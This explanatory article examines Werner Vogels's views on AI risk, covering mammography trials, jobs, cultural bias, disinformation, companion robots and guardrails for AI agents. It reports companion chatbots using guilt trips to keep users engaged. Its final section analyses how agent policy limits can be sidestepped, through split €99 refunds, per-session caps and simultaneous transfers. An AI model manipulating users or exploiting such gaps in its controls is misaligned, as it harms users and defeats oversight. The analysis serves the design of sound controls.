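# How Werner Vogels frames AI risk: augmentation, human oversight and practical harms

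## Werner Vogels and his claim that AI should assist people

Werner Vogels has been the chief technology officer of Amazon since January 2005. According to Spider's Web's *AI nie zna prawdy* (2026), a Polish interview with him, he joined the company in September 2004 as director of systems research. Before that, he spent a decade at Cornell University researching distributed systems, large groups of computers that work together as one service and keep working when some of them fail. He has a doctorate in computer science from the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. He played a large part in building Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power and software over the internet.

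Many people outside the company know him as a speaker and essayist. Each year he publishes technology predictions on his blog, All Things Distributed. The 2027 predictions are the sixth set in a row, according to *Amazon tech guru gives his predictions for the year ahead* (Gibson, 2026). For 14 years he also gave the closing keynote at re:Invent, the AWS conference in Las Vegas. At his last, in December 2025, he told the audience that he had chosen to stop and was not leaving Amazon, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels foresees rise of the ‘renaissance developer’* (2025).

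Vogels has argued for years that AI should help people do their work and that people should stay responsible for its output. Most of the systems he discusses are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce text, code and other output. An agent is an AI system that also takes actions, such as running code or making a booking. Augmentation means using AI to extend what a person can do, with the person still doing or directing the work. Human oversight means people checking, approving, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. A guardrail is a rule or technical limit, set outside the model, on what the system may say or do. Vogels often discusses augmentation and oversight together in his talks, but they are different arrangements, and it matters which one a product offers.

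The best evidence of Vogels's views is his yearly essays, which are dated and run to several thousand words each. Interviews supplement them. Some are long, such as Changelog Interviews' *Werner Vogels predicts the future* (2025), which lasts an hour and a half. Others are more tightly controlled. Capital Brief's *How AWS hopes to shape the future of hallucination machines* describes a "rare, tightly rationed" session with six journalists at re:Invent. All of this material comes from an executive whose employer sells AI, and the predictions also serve as marketing, since AWS offers the 2026 set as an ebook. They are good evidence of what Vogels wants AI to be for, but much weaker evidence of what AI will do to anyone's job.

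### The argument in his essays

*Tech predictions for 2024 and beyond*, published on All Things Distributed, opens with the tools people have built to "augment and amplify their own capabilities", such as the printing press and the assembly line. Vogels addresses the downsides in one sentence, saying that jobs changed, new professions appeared and people adapted. He then applies this pattern to programming, predicting that AI assistants would write unit tests and routine code, look for bugs and upgrade old applications, while developers would "still need to plan and evaluate outputs". He expected this to create more work for developers.

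The assembly line is an awkward example for him because, although it greatly increased what a factory could produce, many of its workers did narrower and less skilled work than the craftsmen before them. A tool can amplify a firm's capabilities without amplifying those of the person using it, and Vogels does not distinguish between the two.

The second step rests on compilers, which translate code written by people into instructions a processor can run. In All Things Distributed's *Tech predictions for 2026 and beyond*, Vogels writes that "every simplification produced greater demand." He recalls that early programmers, who worked in assembly language close to the machine's own instructions, heard that compilers would make them redundant. Instead, programming became easier, far more people took it up, and whole industries grew out of it. He tells a similar story about cloud computing. Operations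 engineers in the 2000s feared automation, but new projects, companies and engineering roles followed.

Vogels also thinks developers are safe because AI lacks knowledge of the business. He says it does not sit in budget meetings and cannot tell that a manager who asks for something fast may really want it cheap. He calls engineers who combine this knowledge with technical depth "renaissance developers". His argument about demand could hold even if AI becomes very capable, but the one about budget meetings looks weaker, because a company can give an AI agent the minutes of those meetings.

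In the same essay, Vogels sums this up as "AI in the human loop, not the other way around". The more familiar phrase, "human in the loop", describes a machine running a process in which a person has a role, such as approving a payment or questioning a diagnosis. Vogels doesn't define his reversed version, but it most naturally means that the person sets the goal and does the work, using AI for parts of it.

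One difference between the arrangements is what happens when the person's attention lapses. If a person is working with AI's help, the work stops, but if they are checking a machine's work, the machine carries on and its errors go through. Checking can also get harder as the machine improves, since a reviewer who has approved 500 correct outputs in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

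Not all of his examples fit the slogan. The 2026 essay predicts that companion robots will take on routine monitoring of elderly or ill people and leave complex decisions to human caregivers, which is augmentation. But it also describes a disabled child whose family bought Astro, Amazon's home robot, for the hours when professional care was not available. The family may well have been better off with it, but in those hours the robot was replacing a caregiver, not assisting one. 钛媒体's *Werner Vogels谈亚马逊的AI理念*, a Chinese report of October 2026, sums up his philosophy as constraining agents and leaving final judgment to people, which is ordinary human oversight, the arrangement his slogan reverses.

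The third step is temperament. In *Tech predictions for 2027 and beyond*, Vogels (2026) calls himself a "techno optimist" and says he also sees "the dark side". He describes the dark side as human threats such as malicious acts, bad actors and an unpredictable geopolitical landscape, and wants technologists to give it "equal energy". The passage does not obviously cover AI systems that do damage with no malicious person behind them, although he talks elsewhere about the need for guardrails on agents.

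He also expects people to go on valuing human work for its own sake. In *Predictions 2027 and beyond* (Vellante, 2026), he compares the appeal of human authorship to that of organic food, saying that "human becomes sort of the new organic". This claim is about what buyers will prefer, and it offers limited comfort about employment because organic food sells at a premium alongside a much larger market for conventional food.

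### Breast screening

Vogels likes to cite a Swedish study of AI in cancer detection. According to *Werner Vogels*, a profile on CEOInterviews.AI, he says the AI found "30% more cancers than one radiologist" and did as well as two. He concludes that AI will assist clinicians rather than replace them. The site uses AI to help compile executives' remarks from interview transcripts.

The 30% figure matches the MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in The Lancet in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, according to Lund University, software first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them. HealthDay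 (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading and left 19 out of the analysis.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening missed and were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer rates below come from HealthDay, the sensitivity and specificity from epocrates, and the detection rates from the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

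| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These are good results, with some limits. The 12% drop in interval cancers amounts to about 11 cases in a group of some 53,000 women, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that it was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI support was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and they found that it was not.

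The rise in sensitivity was significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises whenever screening finds more, including any cancers that would never have made a woman ill. The expert panel thinks most of the gain is real, because the additional cancers were mostly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, but none of these figures measures deaths.

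Vogels gives roughly the right size for the effect but misdescribes the comparison. The AI group, in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, had 29% more cancers detected than the group with two radiologists per mammogram. His remark that AI did as well as two radiologists fits a different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which tested replacing one or both radiologists with AI and found similar detection rates. According to the same systematic review, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and a radiologist paired with AI found 1.04 times as many.

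In MASAI itself, AI replaced some of the radiologists' work. About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means 100 mammograms need about 110 readings with AI instead of the standard 200, a reduction close to the 44% that the trial reported. A doctor with better tools still makes the decision about each woman, but radiologists as a group lose nearly half their reading. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so in Sweden the saved hours probably go to other patients. A health system with enough radiologists could use the same result to employ fewer of them, and the trial produced no evidence against doing so.

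The software also acted first, determining how much human attention each mammogram would get, which is hard to reconcile with AI joining a loop that a person runs. Screening is also a favourable case for AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software flags something in an image. It treats open-ended diagnosis, in which a clinician must interpret unstructured information, as a separate question.

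### Jobs

In September 2026 Vogels told an interview programme called On the Record that fear of mass job losses is "a media story more than anything else" and that "there is absolutely no evidence that jobs are disappearing". He suggested that people might instead move from "paper pushing" to work that needs judgment and creativity. These quotations come from the *Werner Vogels* profile, whose text is garbled in places, so the exact wording may be unreliable, but the substance is consistent with what he told Fortune two months earlier. *Amazon's CTO on how developers can ride out the AI-powered coding wave* (Nolan, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that worry about AI displacing junior engineers was mostly noise. He had been less certain in his last re:Invent keynote, where, by SiliconANGLE's account, he asked "Will AI take my job?" and answered "Maybe".

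"Absolutely no evidence" is a sweeping claim, and Amazon's own record is mixed. The company cut 14,000 corporate jobs in 2025, about 4% of its roughly 350,000 corporate staff (Fore, 2026, *Amazon exec says AI won’t wipe out white-collar jobs*). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive and Vogels's boss, denied that those cuts had to do with AI (Rogelberg, *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI*). But earlier that year Jassy himself had said that AI would probably mean fewer jobs at the company, so the prediction did not come only from the media. Edwards (2025), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says AI will probably mean fewer jobs*, reported his statement alongside 27,000 earlier job cuts.

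By contrast, Fore reports that Amazon was hiring 11,000 graduates and interns in 2026 and had more developers than two years before. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, has called replacing junior staff with AI one of the dumbest ideas he has heard. For Amazon's warehouses, however, Fortune (2025) describes a New York Times investigation into internal plans to automate around 75% of operations, which might let the company avoid about 600,000 future hires. This would reduce the number of jobs without layoffs, because the positions would never be filled in the first place.

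The milder version of Vogels's claim, that AI has not yet eliminated jobs on a massive scale, is easier to defend. Amazon's record is consistent with it, but does not support treating the worry about job losses as something journalists made up.

### Compilers and agents

Most of his optimism about jobs rests on the compiler analogy, which was easier to accept when AI tools completed a few lines at a time. A compiler uses fixed rules to translate a program in which a person has already decided what should happen. Programmers trust the result and almost never read it. An agent starts from a description in ordinary language, makes many of the decisions the description leaves open, writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails. It can therefore take over a programmer's whole assignment, while a compiler handles only one step. The agent's output can also differ from one attempt to the next, and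 Vogels himself insists that someone has to review it.

Amazon has started to rewrite its job descriptions accordingly. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) presents a revised guideline for the company's software engineers that gives the most weight to outcomes and less to the choice of tools. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team, Velocity Labs, took less than a week to turn an idea for an open-source AI model into a public release. The guideline makes engineers responsible for results, which is consistent with Vogels's view of their role, but it does not settle how many engineers Amazon will need.

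The economic half of the analogy may still hold. If agents let one developer do the work of three, employment stays level when demand for software triples and grows when demand rises by more than that. Demand grew enough to sustain employment after compilers and the cloud arrived, but these are favorable examples. The people who once did calculations by hand for observatories and laboratories, whose job title was "computer", lost their occupation despite an enormous rise in demand for calculation, because machines did the additional work too.

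Developers could fare like the assembly programmers or like the human computers, depending on how much of the new demand agents can meet without them. AWS already sells agents that can recruit, write code and process claims, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Amazon's growing number of developers gives Vogels some support, although a cloud company would probably be hiring engineers during an AI boom even if the analogy were unsound.

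## Cultural bias, disinformation and misplaced trust

Vogels regards fear of mass job losses as mostly a media story, but he takes several other harms seriously. In his yearly predictions, he has written about language models that misread cultures, false claims that spread faster than people can check them, and companion robots that could abuse lonely people's trust. Each time, he proposes more technology, designed with more care, though the evidence for this approach is uneven.

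### Western text, Western answers

A language model learns from its training text which words are likely to come next. If most of that text comes from one culture, the model defaults to that culture's habits whenever a question doesn't specify a setting. Drew Breunig's reply to Vogels, *LLMs generate average content. But the average is different in every culture*, makes a similar point.

In his predictions for 2024, on All Things Distributed, Vogels attributes cultural bias mostly to training data. Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers train on, is roughly 46% English. He adds that an even greater share of the available content is culturally Western, regardless of language.

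His main example comes from *Having Beer after Prayer?* by Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), a Georgia Institute of Technology study. One of its Arabic prompts translates as "After Maghrib prayer I'm going with friends to drink". Maghrib is the Muslim sunset prayer. The sample completions include coffee and hibiscus, but also wine, whisky and tequila.

The researchers built 628 such prompts from posts on Twitter/X, 250 with a reference to Arab culture and 378 neutral. They also compiled 20,368 Arab and Western names, dishes, drinks, places and other items, and tested 16 models. For each prompt, they compared Arab items with Western ones, pair by pair, and counted how often the model gave the Western item the higher probability. On the prompts that referred to Arab culture, a model that used the context well would score close to 0%. The models typically scored 40% to 60%, about the same as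 on the neutral prompts.

A model with no preference would score 50%, so the result mainly shows that the models ignored the context, although Naous and colleagues read it as a preference for Western items. That is still a poor result for a sentence that mentions prayer, and other tests in the study showed a clearer bias. The models persistently used the word "poor" in stories about characters with Arab names, and used "wealthy" more often in stories about characters with Western names. Most models were also worse at recognising Arab place names than Western ones, by up to 20 points on a standard accuracy score.

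Vogels reports the drinking example correctly but takes too much comfort from its other half, in which a model built for Arabic suggested tea or coffee. In 2025 he said that an Arabic-language model would not make the mistake because "it understands the cultural context" (Geronimo, 2025, *Amazon’s Werner Vogels on how cloud, data, and culture are shaping AI*). He expects many models to coexist, each rooted in the culture it serves, and the article gives examples from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Southeast Asia.

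The study he relies on contradicts him here. Models trained only on Arabic text generally showed less Western bias than multilingual ones, but they still showed a lot. To find out why, Naous and colleagues trained simple word-counting models on six Arabic text collections and gave them the same test. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia showed the most Western bias, because many Wikipedia articles in Arabic cover Western subjects. International news and web pages came next, and the researchers suspect that machine translation from English explains some of the web result. Local news and tweets produced the least bias.

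Balancing the training data may not be enough either. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models perform poorly on Arabic names and terms that are also ordinary words, or that resemble words in other languages written in Arabic script. The way models split text into pieces makes this worse.

### Newer models

The models in the Georgia Tech study are now old, but the bias persists in newer ones. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares 840 answers by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini to personal dilemmas, across ten countries and seven languages, with responses from those countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The models' answers were on average 0.76 points more individualist than those of the local population, and 1.85 points more in Nigeria. The gap was wider for dilemmas about marriage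 and gender roles.

Japan was the exception, where the models' answers were less individualist than Japanese people are, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes. So a model can also fail by exaggerating a country's traditional character. Asking in the local language did not reliably fix the problem, since it made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, and made no real difference to GPT-5.4's. Naming the user's country had a large effect on all three.

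Researchers disagree about why language models lean Western. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation as Vogels, that models absorb the assumptions of the mostly English text they are trained on. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) disputes this because it found the same lean in models from the United States, Europe and China and in one Saudi-Chinese model. Three of the Chinese models showed the lean even though they were trained on large amounts of Chinese text. The paper attributes much of the lean to the test itself, which consists of ten survey questions in English.

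That is a fair objection to the survey studies, but it does not apply to the Georgia Tech result, which came from Arabic posts rather than a survey. The bias looks real, although its size depends considerably on how researchers measure it. Vogels's expectation that local text will produce a model with local values has less support.

### Can models correct each other?

Vogels proposed two remedies in his predictions for 2024. One is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. With AI feedback, another model does the comparing. The other is debate, in which several copies of a model answer a question, criticise one another's answers and settle on a joint one. Vogels liked both partly because they need less human labour.

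Copies of one model may share its blind spots. If they all interpret "a drink" as alcohol, none will flag the error. A judge with the same bias will reward the wrong answer, and training will then strengthen the bias.

In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate between copies of a model reduces cultural bias. They wrote 100 questions about food, festivals, manners and other everyday matters, in both English and Chinese, and tried three ways of answering them. The model answered directly, its copies debated, or its copies debated after each was given a cultural persona, such as a Kenyan health worker or a Jordanian caterer. A panel of AI judges then voted on whether each answer favoured one culture. The table gives the share of answers the panel considered neutral.

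| Model and language | Direct answer | Plain debate | Debate with cultural personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 69% | 59% | 86% |
| Mistral-Large, English | 62% | 40% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 81% | 63% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 77% | 47% | 83% |
| Mistral-Large, Chinese | 60% | 34% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 73% | 58% | 75% |

Plain debate, the kind Vogels described, did worse than no debate in all six rows. But when Tan and colleagues averaged the scores of eight individual AI judges, plain debate helped in three rows and hurt in three. Debate with personas beat direct answers on both measures. The copies apparently need to be given different starting points for their debate to be useful.

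These numbers call for some caution. Tan and colleagues ran each test only once, and the panel's judges had cultural personas much like the debaters', which may have favoured the debate method. The personas are also somewhat stereotyped. One young man from Guangzhou, who values harmony and respects his elders, represents all of East Asia. A neutral answer is also not always a good one, since someone in Amman who asks what to cook for a wedding probably does not want a list of dishes from around the world.

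The experiment is more discouraging about AI feedback, although it did not test that training method. The judges disagreed about identical text. One rated 99% of GPT-4o's direct English answers as unbiased, and another rated only 10% as unbiased. A developer who trained a model on the first judge's ratings would learn almost nothing about bias because nearly every answer passes, and with the second judge nearly every answer fails. A person has to decide which judge is right, which brings back the human labour Vogels hoped to save.

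Vogels does not mention a cheaper fix tested in the Georgia Tech study. Putting a few Arab examples before the prompt reduced the Western score for most models, while adding only the label "Arab" had little effect.

### Local manners and open data

In an October 2026 interview with 钛媒体, Vogels also raised the issue of manners. He said the Dutch have a reputation for rudeness because they say what they think, and that a model trained on Dutch history and texts would be just as blunt. He argued that if a company wants people to trust its model, the model has to speak the way they expect as well as use their language or dialect. In China, this includes showing respect as Chinese people do.

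Vogels is probably right about what wins customers, but manners affect how much people trust an answer without making it more accurate. People are less likely to question a wrong answer when it is courteous and in flawless local style than when it is blunt. A company that follows this advice therefore has more reason to check its facts, a connection Vogels does not make.

It also matters who defines the local culture. Breunig expects governments to pay for their own models, partly to control information, and cites a speech in which Vladimir Putin objected to systems that reflect Western ethics and public policy. A state-funded model could be culturally fluent and still leave out whatever the government dislikes. Vogels's vision of many models, each rooted in its own culture, includes no obvious protection against such omissions.

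Open training data would help somewhat. Many developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that others can run it. Vogels told 钛媒体 that he would like them to publish the training data too, so that people could see what a model had learned from. The Georgia Tech researchers needed access to the text of Arabic Wikipedia to show how Western it was. When training data is closed, outsiders can measure the bias in a model's answers but have to guess at its source. Even with open data, somebody still has to do the analysis and pay for a better model.

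### Checking facts at the speed of lies

A year after writing about culture, Vogels turned to disinformation in All Things Distributed's *Tech predictions for 2025 and beyond*. He writes that investigators working from public photos, maps and records can take weeks or months to establish what happened, while anyone can post a doctored image in a moment. He predicts that AI tools will close this gap in speed, "allowing accurate information to flow as rapidly as disinformation", and that this will help restore trust in the news.

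Vogels names three tools that could save journalists a lot of time. TrustNet is a browser extension that shows people crowdsourced fact-checks as they read, GeoSpy estimates where a photo was taken, and Proem compares news claims with academic research. These tools are less neutral than Vogels suggests, though, because a program that can locate a war crime from a photo could also help a stalker find a victim. AI also helps people produce falsehoods faster, so faster checking won't necessarily help fact-checkers catch up.

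A quick fact-check also has to be right, and readers have to respond to it sensibly. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed political headlines to more than 2,000 Americans, some of whom also saw ChatGPT's verdict. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true from false, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People were less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly labelled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its verdict was uncertain.

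Current models make fewer mistakes than that early ChatGPT, but a tool that checks every headline can still give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 headlines are false and that a tool correctly judges 90% of both the true and the false ones. It flags 45 false headlines and 95 true ones. About two in three warnings are then wrong, and readers who notice will start ignoring them. At 99% accuracy, the tool flags about 50 false headlines and 10 true ones, which makes it much more useful.

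Conversation seems to work better than labels. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is some of the best evidence for Vogels's optimism. However, the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, and the participants had agreed to take part in a study. Most people who see a false post will never discuss it with a chatbot.

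People who do not care about the truth can use the same ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The models persuaded people largely by including many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

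This is a serious problem for Vogels's prediction, which assumes that accurate information loses to disinformation because it is slower, and that better tools would close the gap. If models persuade by producing many plausible claims quickly, faster tools help both sides, and they may help people spreading disinformation more because those people do not have to check their claims. The experiments do not show that disinformation will win, but they give little reason to expect the even contest he described.

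His own emphasis has shifted since then. None of the five predictions for 2027 that Amazon (2026) summarises is about public disinformation. In WeAreDevelopers' *Staying Curious in an AI World* (2026), a conversation from November, he discusses deepfakes as a tool for large-scale financial fraud. Such fraud is a narrower problem than public disinformation, and probably an easier one, because a bank can call a customer back before sending the money.

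### Robots that people love

In the 2025 essay, Vogels also complained that companies engineer "every swipe, headline, and notification" to hook people. A year later, in his All Things Distributed predictions for 2026, he argued for machines that people become attached to.

His argument starts from loneliness, which he says affects one in six people worldwide. He cites a study in which 95% of dementia patients who regularly spent time with Paro, a robotic seal, had beneficial interactions, with less agitation, depression and loneliness. At Boston Children's Hospital, he writes, children were more eager to engage with a robot called Huggable than with a character on a screen or with the staff. His explanation is that people tend to see life in anything that moves by itself, and he notes that more than half of Roomba owners name their vacuum cleaners. Families who own Amazon's Astro treat it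 as a family member and miss it when it is away.

The figure for Paro is hard to interpret without a comparison. Moyle and colleagues (2017) provided one in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, a trial with 415 people in 28 Australian care homes. Some had sessions with Paro, some had the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest had their usual care. Paro did better than usual care on mood and agitation. Compared with the switched-off seal, its only advantage was that people looked at it and talked to it more. Much of the comfort may come from holding something soft. If so, care homes could provide much of it with a cheaper toy, and Paro's benefits are weaker evidence for the value of AI.

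Vogels writes that companies need strong controls so that companion robots that people trust "never exploit that trust to influence users' decisions or shape their beliefs". Taken literally, this would rule out some of what he praises, since Astro looks for people around the house to remind them about their medication, and a reminder is meant to influence a decision. The rule therefore depends on what "exploit" means, which he does not define. A workable rule might let robots steer people only towards goals that they, or those legally responsible for them, have chosen.

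Existing companion apps would fail that test. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) studied 1,200 real goodbyes on popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a guilt trip, a teaser or another tactic to keep the user from leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

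The evidence on dependence is less clear. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the heavier users may have been lonelier to begin with. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it.

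Both studies concern chatbots, not robots, and neither is about the frail elderly people Vogels mainly has in mind. But if he is right that a moving body makes the attachment stronger, the same tactics should work better when a robot uses them. Someone with dementia would also have difficulty noticing them.

Vogels leaves the controls to the companies that build the robots, which also gain when people spend more time with them or buy more. Amazon's conflict of interest would be unusually direct, because its robot reminds people to take their medicine and the company also runs an online pharmacy. A ban on selling through companion robots, checked by outside testers, would be easier to verify than a promise not to exploit trust.

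## Human responsibility for AI-written code and AI agents

Vogels leaves the controls on companion robots to the companies that make them, but he is much more specific about software, his own field. He holds that a person is always responsible for what an AI system writes or does, and that technical limits should restrict the system from outside. But whether that person can prevent a mistake depends on how good the limits and the checking are.

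### Code that nobody has read

The "renaissance developer" was the theme of Vogels's last re:Invent keynote, in December 2025. According to SiliconANGLE, this developer is curious, thinks about whole systems, communicates well and, like Leonardo da Vinci, has many interests. In July 2026 Vogels told Nolan that this developer is "T-shaped", with deep expertise in one area and enough breadth to understand the people it serves. He advises his own engineers to spend one afternoon a week reading a paper or testing a new tool.

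Most of this advice would have applied in 1995, but the part about ownership is specific to AI. Vogels accepts "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes it, as long as that person pays close attention to the result. "The work is yours, not that of the tools," he said in the keynote. He is strictest about regulated industries and safety-critical systems, telling Nolan, "You can't say to the regulator, oh, AI made a mistake." If a bank's software miscalculates interest, the bank owes its customers the money even if AI wrote the code.

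Owning code in this sense requires understanding it. A developer who writes a function by hand usually understands it by the time it works, but one who receives 500 lines from AI has to read them afterwards to understand them. When AI produces code faster than people can read and understand it, the backlog that builds up is called verification debt.

Suppose a team can carefully review 2,000 lines a day while its AI tools write 5,000. After 20 working days the team has 60,000 unread lines, which would take another 30 days to review even if the tools stopped. Nobody knows where the faults are in those lines, whereas developers often know about the shortcuts they took in code they wrote themselves.

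Vogels's main remedy is code review. He calls it "the control point to restore balance", while admitting that everyone hates it. But review is also the slow step that created the backlog, so a team has to generate less code or automate some of the checking.

AWS is already doing the latter. *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) describes a system of agents that the company's Strands team uses for much of its daily engineering. The agents reproduce reported bugs, write and test fixes, and review changes, working for hours at a time. They also built the Rust version of the team's toolkit for making agents. Engineers can still answer for all of this work, as Vogels wants. But if agents review the code as well as write it, review no longer guarantees that a person has judged it.

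### Proof as an outside check

A language model produces likely text, and wrong code can look as likely as correct code. In a blog post before the keynote, Vogels warned that with bad input "you get really convincing garbage out". Asking the same model to check its work may only produce another plausible answer, so he wants a check that works on a different principle.

The technique Vogels promotes most is automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to prove that software has a particular property. For example, a proof can show that a sorting function will sort any list, within the proof's assumptions, whereas a thousand tests show only that it sorted a thousand lists correctly.

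In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems*, Vogels (2026) interviews Cook, the Amazon scientist whose team works on automated reasoning. Cook says AWS has spent ten years proving properties of its most security-critical software, such as its cryptography, and can now run the same tools on changes that AI agents make. Amazon also analyzes how data moves through its services to enforce rules such as "credentials are never logged". For agents, Cook gives the example of proving that a bank's system will not share information between its consumer and investment arms.

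Cook acknowledges that some of these problems are extremely hard to compute and that others have no general solution. People also disagree about what their own rules mean, and ordinary language is difficult to translate into formal logic. Amazon sells a service that checks AI output this way, and Cook says it verifies accuracy "by up to 99%". A figure below 100% is odd for a mathematical proof, but the missing 1% probably comes from the translation, which happens before any proof begins.

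A proof also shows only that the code meets its specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Somebody has to notice that the specification is incomplete. This is still a considerable improvement over reviewing the code itself, because a specification can be much shorter, and a person who could never read 60,000 lines of code may be able to read two pages of rules carefully.

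### What Vogels said in Shenzhen

Vogels set out his view of agents most fully in the October 2026 interview with 钛媒体 in Shenzhen. He said people now trusted agents to complete tasks alone, though he did not think agents were built very differently from earlier systems. Without good guardrails, he thought, they could take wrong actions, and a more capable agent could do more damage.

Vogels said that whoever builds an agent is responsible for its behaviour and must therefore be able to control it. He added that AI is a human creation with no independent will, so people remain responsible for anything an agent does. Discussing recent cases where agents had acted in ways their developers had not expected, he said the people who build and deploy agents need to set boundaries. He said customers should get a tightly sealed sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do only what they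 have specified. In finance, life sciences and healthcare, or wherever lives are at stake, he thought people might have to review everything before an agent acts.

The limits come from Dogwood, a language for writing rules about agents that AWS released as open source in the summer of 2026. An agent proposes a "tool call", such as paying a refund, and a separate program, the policy engine, allows or rejects it. The model plays no part in enforcement, so tricking it doesn't change the rules. AWS blocks every action by default, and each rule allows a specific exception. Strands Box, the sandbox Vogels recommends, likewise checks what an agent has already done before letting it run commands or code (Zorz, 2026, *Strands Box*).

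Dogwood extends an older AWS language, Cedar, which evaluates each request on its own. Dogwood rules can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares was granted within the previous hour.

Vogels also recommends Strands Decider, a small open-source model that AWS announced in October (Nonato de Paula, 2026, *Introducing Strands Decider 2B*). Vogels said that an agent that is unsure whether to act needs only a yes or no and a confidence score, not a 50-page answer. The second version gives a probability for each of up to 255 options that a developer supplies, according to Faisal (2026), in *AWS Ships Strands Decider v2*.

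A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that decisions scored at 90% turn out to be right about 90% of the time. *Strands Decider* (Brooker, 2026) assesses this with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A 90% prediction scores 0.01 when it is right (0.1 squared) and 0.81 when it is wrong (0.9 squared), which heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Brooker, an AWS engineer, found that a design with about four times as many parameters was more accurate and better calibrated in one benchmark, so the small model gives up some of both for its speed and low cost.

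Vogels presents Dogwood and Decider as parts of one approach, but they provide very different levels of assurance. Decider is a model, so it is not a guardrail in the sense that Dogwood's rules are. Even if it were right 99% of the time, it would misjudge about 10 actions in every 1,000. It is safer to let Decider choose only among actions that Dogwood already permits.

### A refund agent

A retailer might let its agent pay refunds of up to €100 without approval. The policy engine blocks any larger refund until a person approves it, even if a customer gets the model to attempt a €5,000 refund. This is a strength of Vogels's approach, because the limit on any single refund holds even when the model is completely wrong.

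However, the rule applies to each refund separately. The agent could pay €99 fifty times, or €4,950 in all, and every payment would pass. This could happen without a malicious agent if a customer discovered a complaint that always works and posted it online.

Dogwood can keep a running total. With a cap of €500 a day, the engine allows five refunds of €99, which total €495, and rejects the sixth. But according to AWS's documentation, the engine counts only within one session, a series of requests that share an ID. The calling software supplies that ID, and each new session restarts the count. If the retailer opens a session for each customer, which would be a natural design, fifty customers can still receive €99 each.

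The retailer could also require the agent to look up the order first and find a returned item. The table shows the effect of each additional rule.

| Rule | What it blocks | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above €100 without approval | A single refund of €5,000 | Fifty refunds of €99 |
| At most €500 a day in one session | The sixth €99 refund in that session | One €99 refund in each of fifty sessions |
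| The order record must show a return | Refunds for items the record shows as kept | Refunds based on a mistaken record |

Timing can also let transfers exceed a cap. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 limit. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, so it rejects the third.

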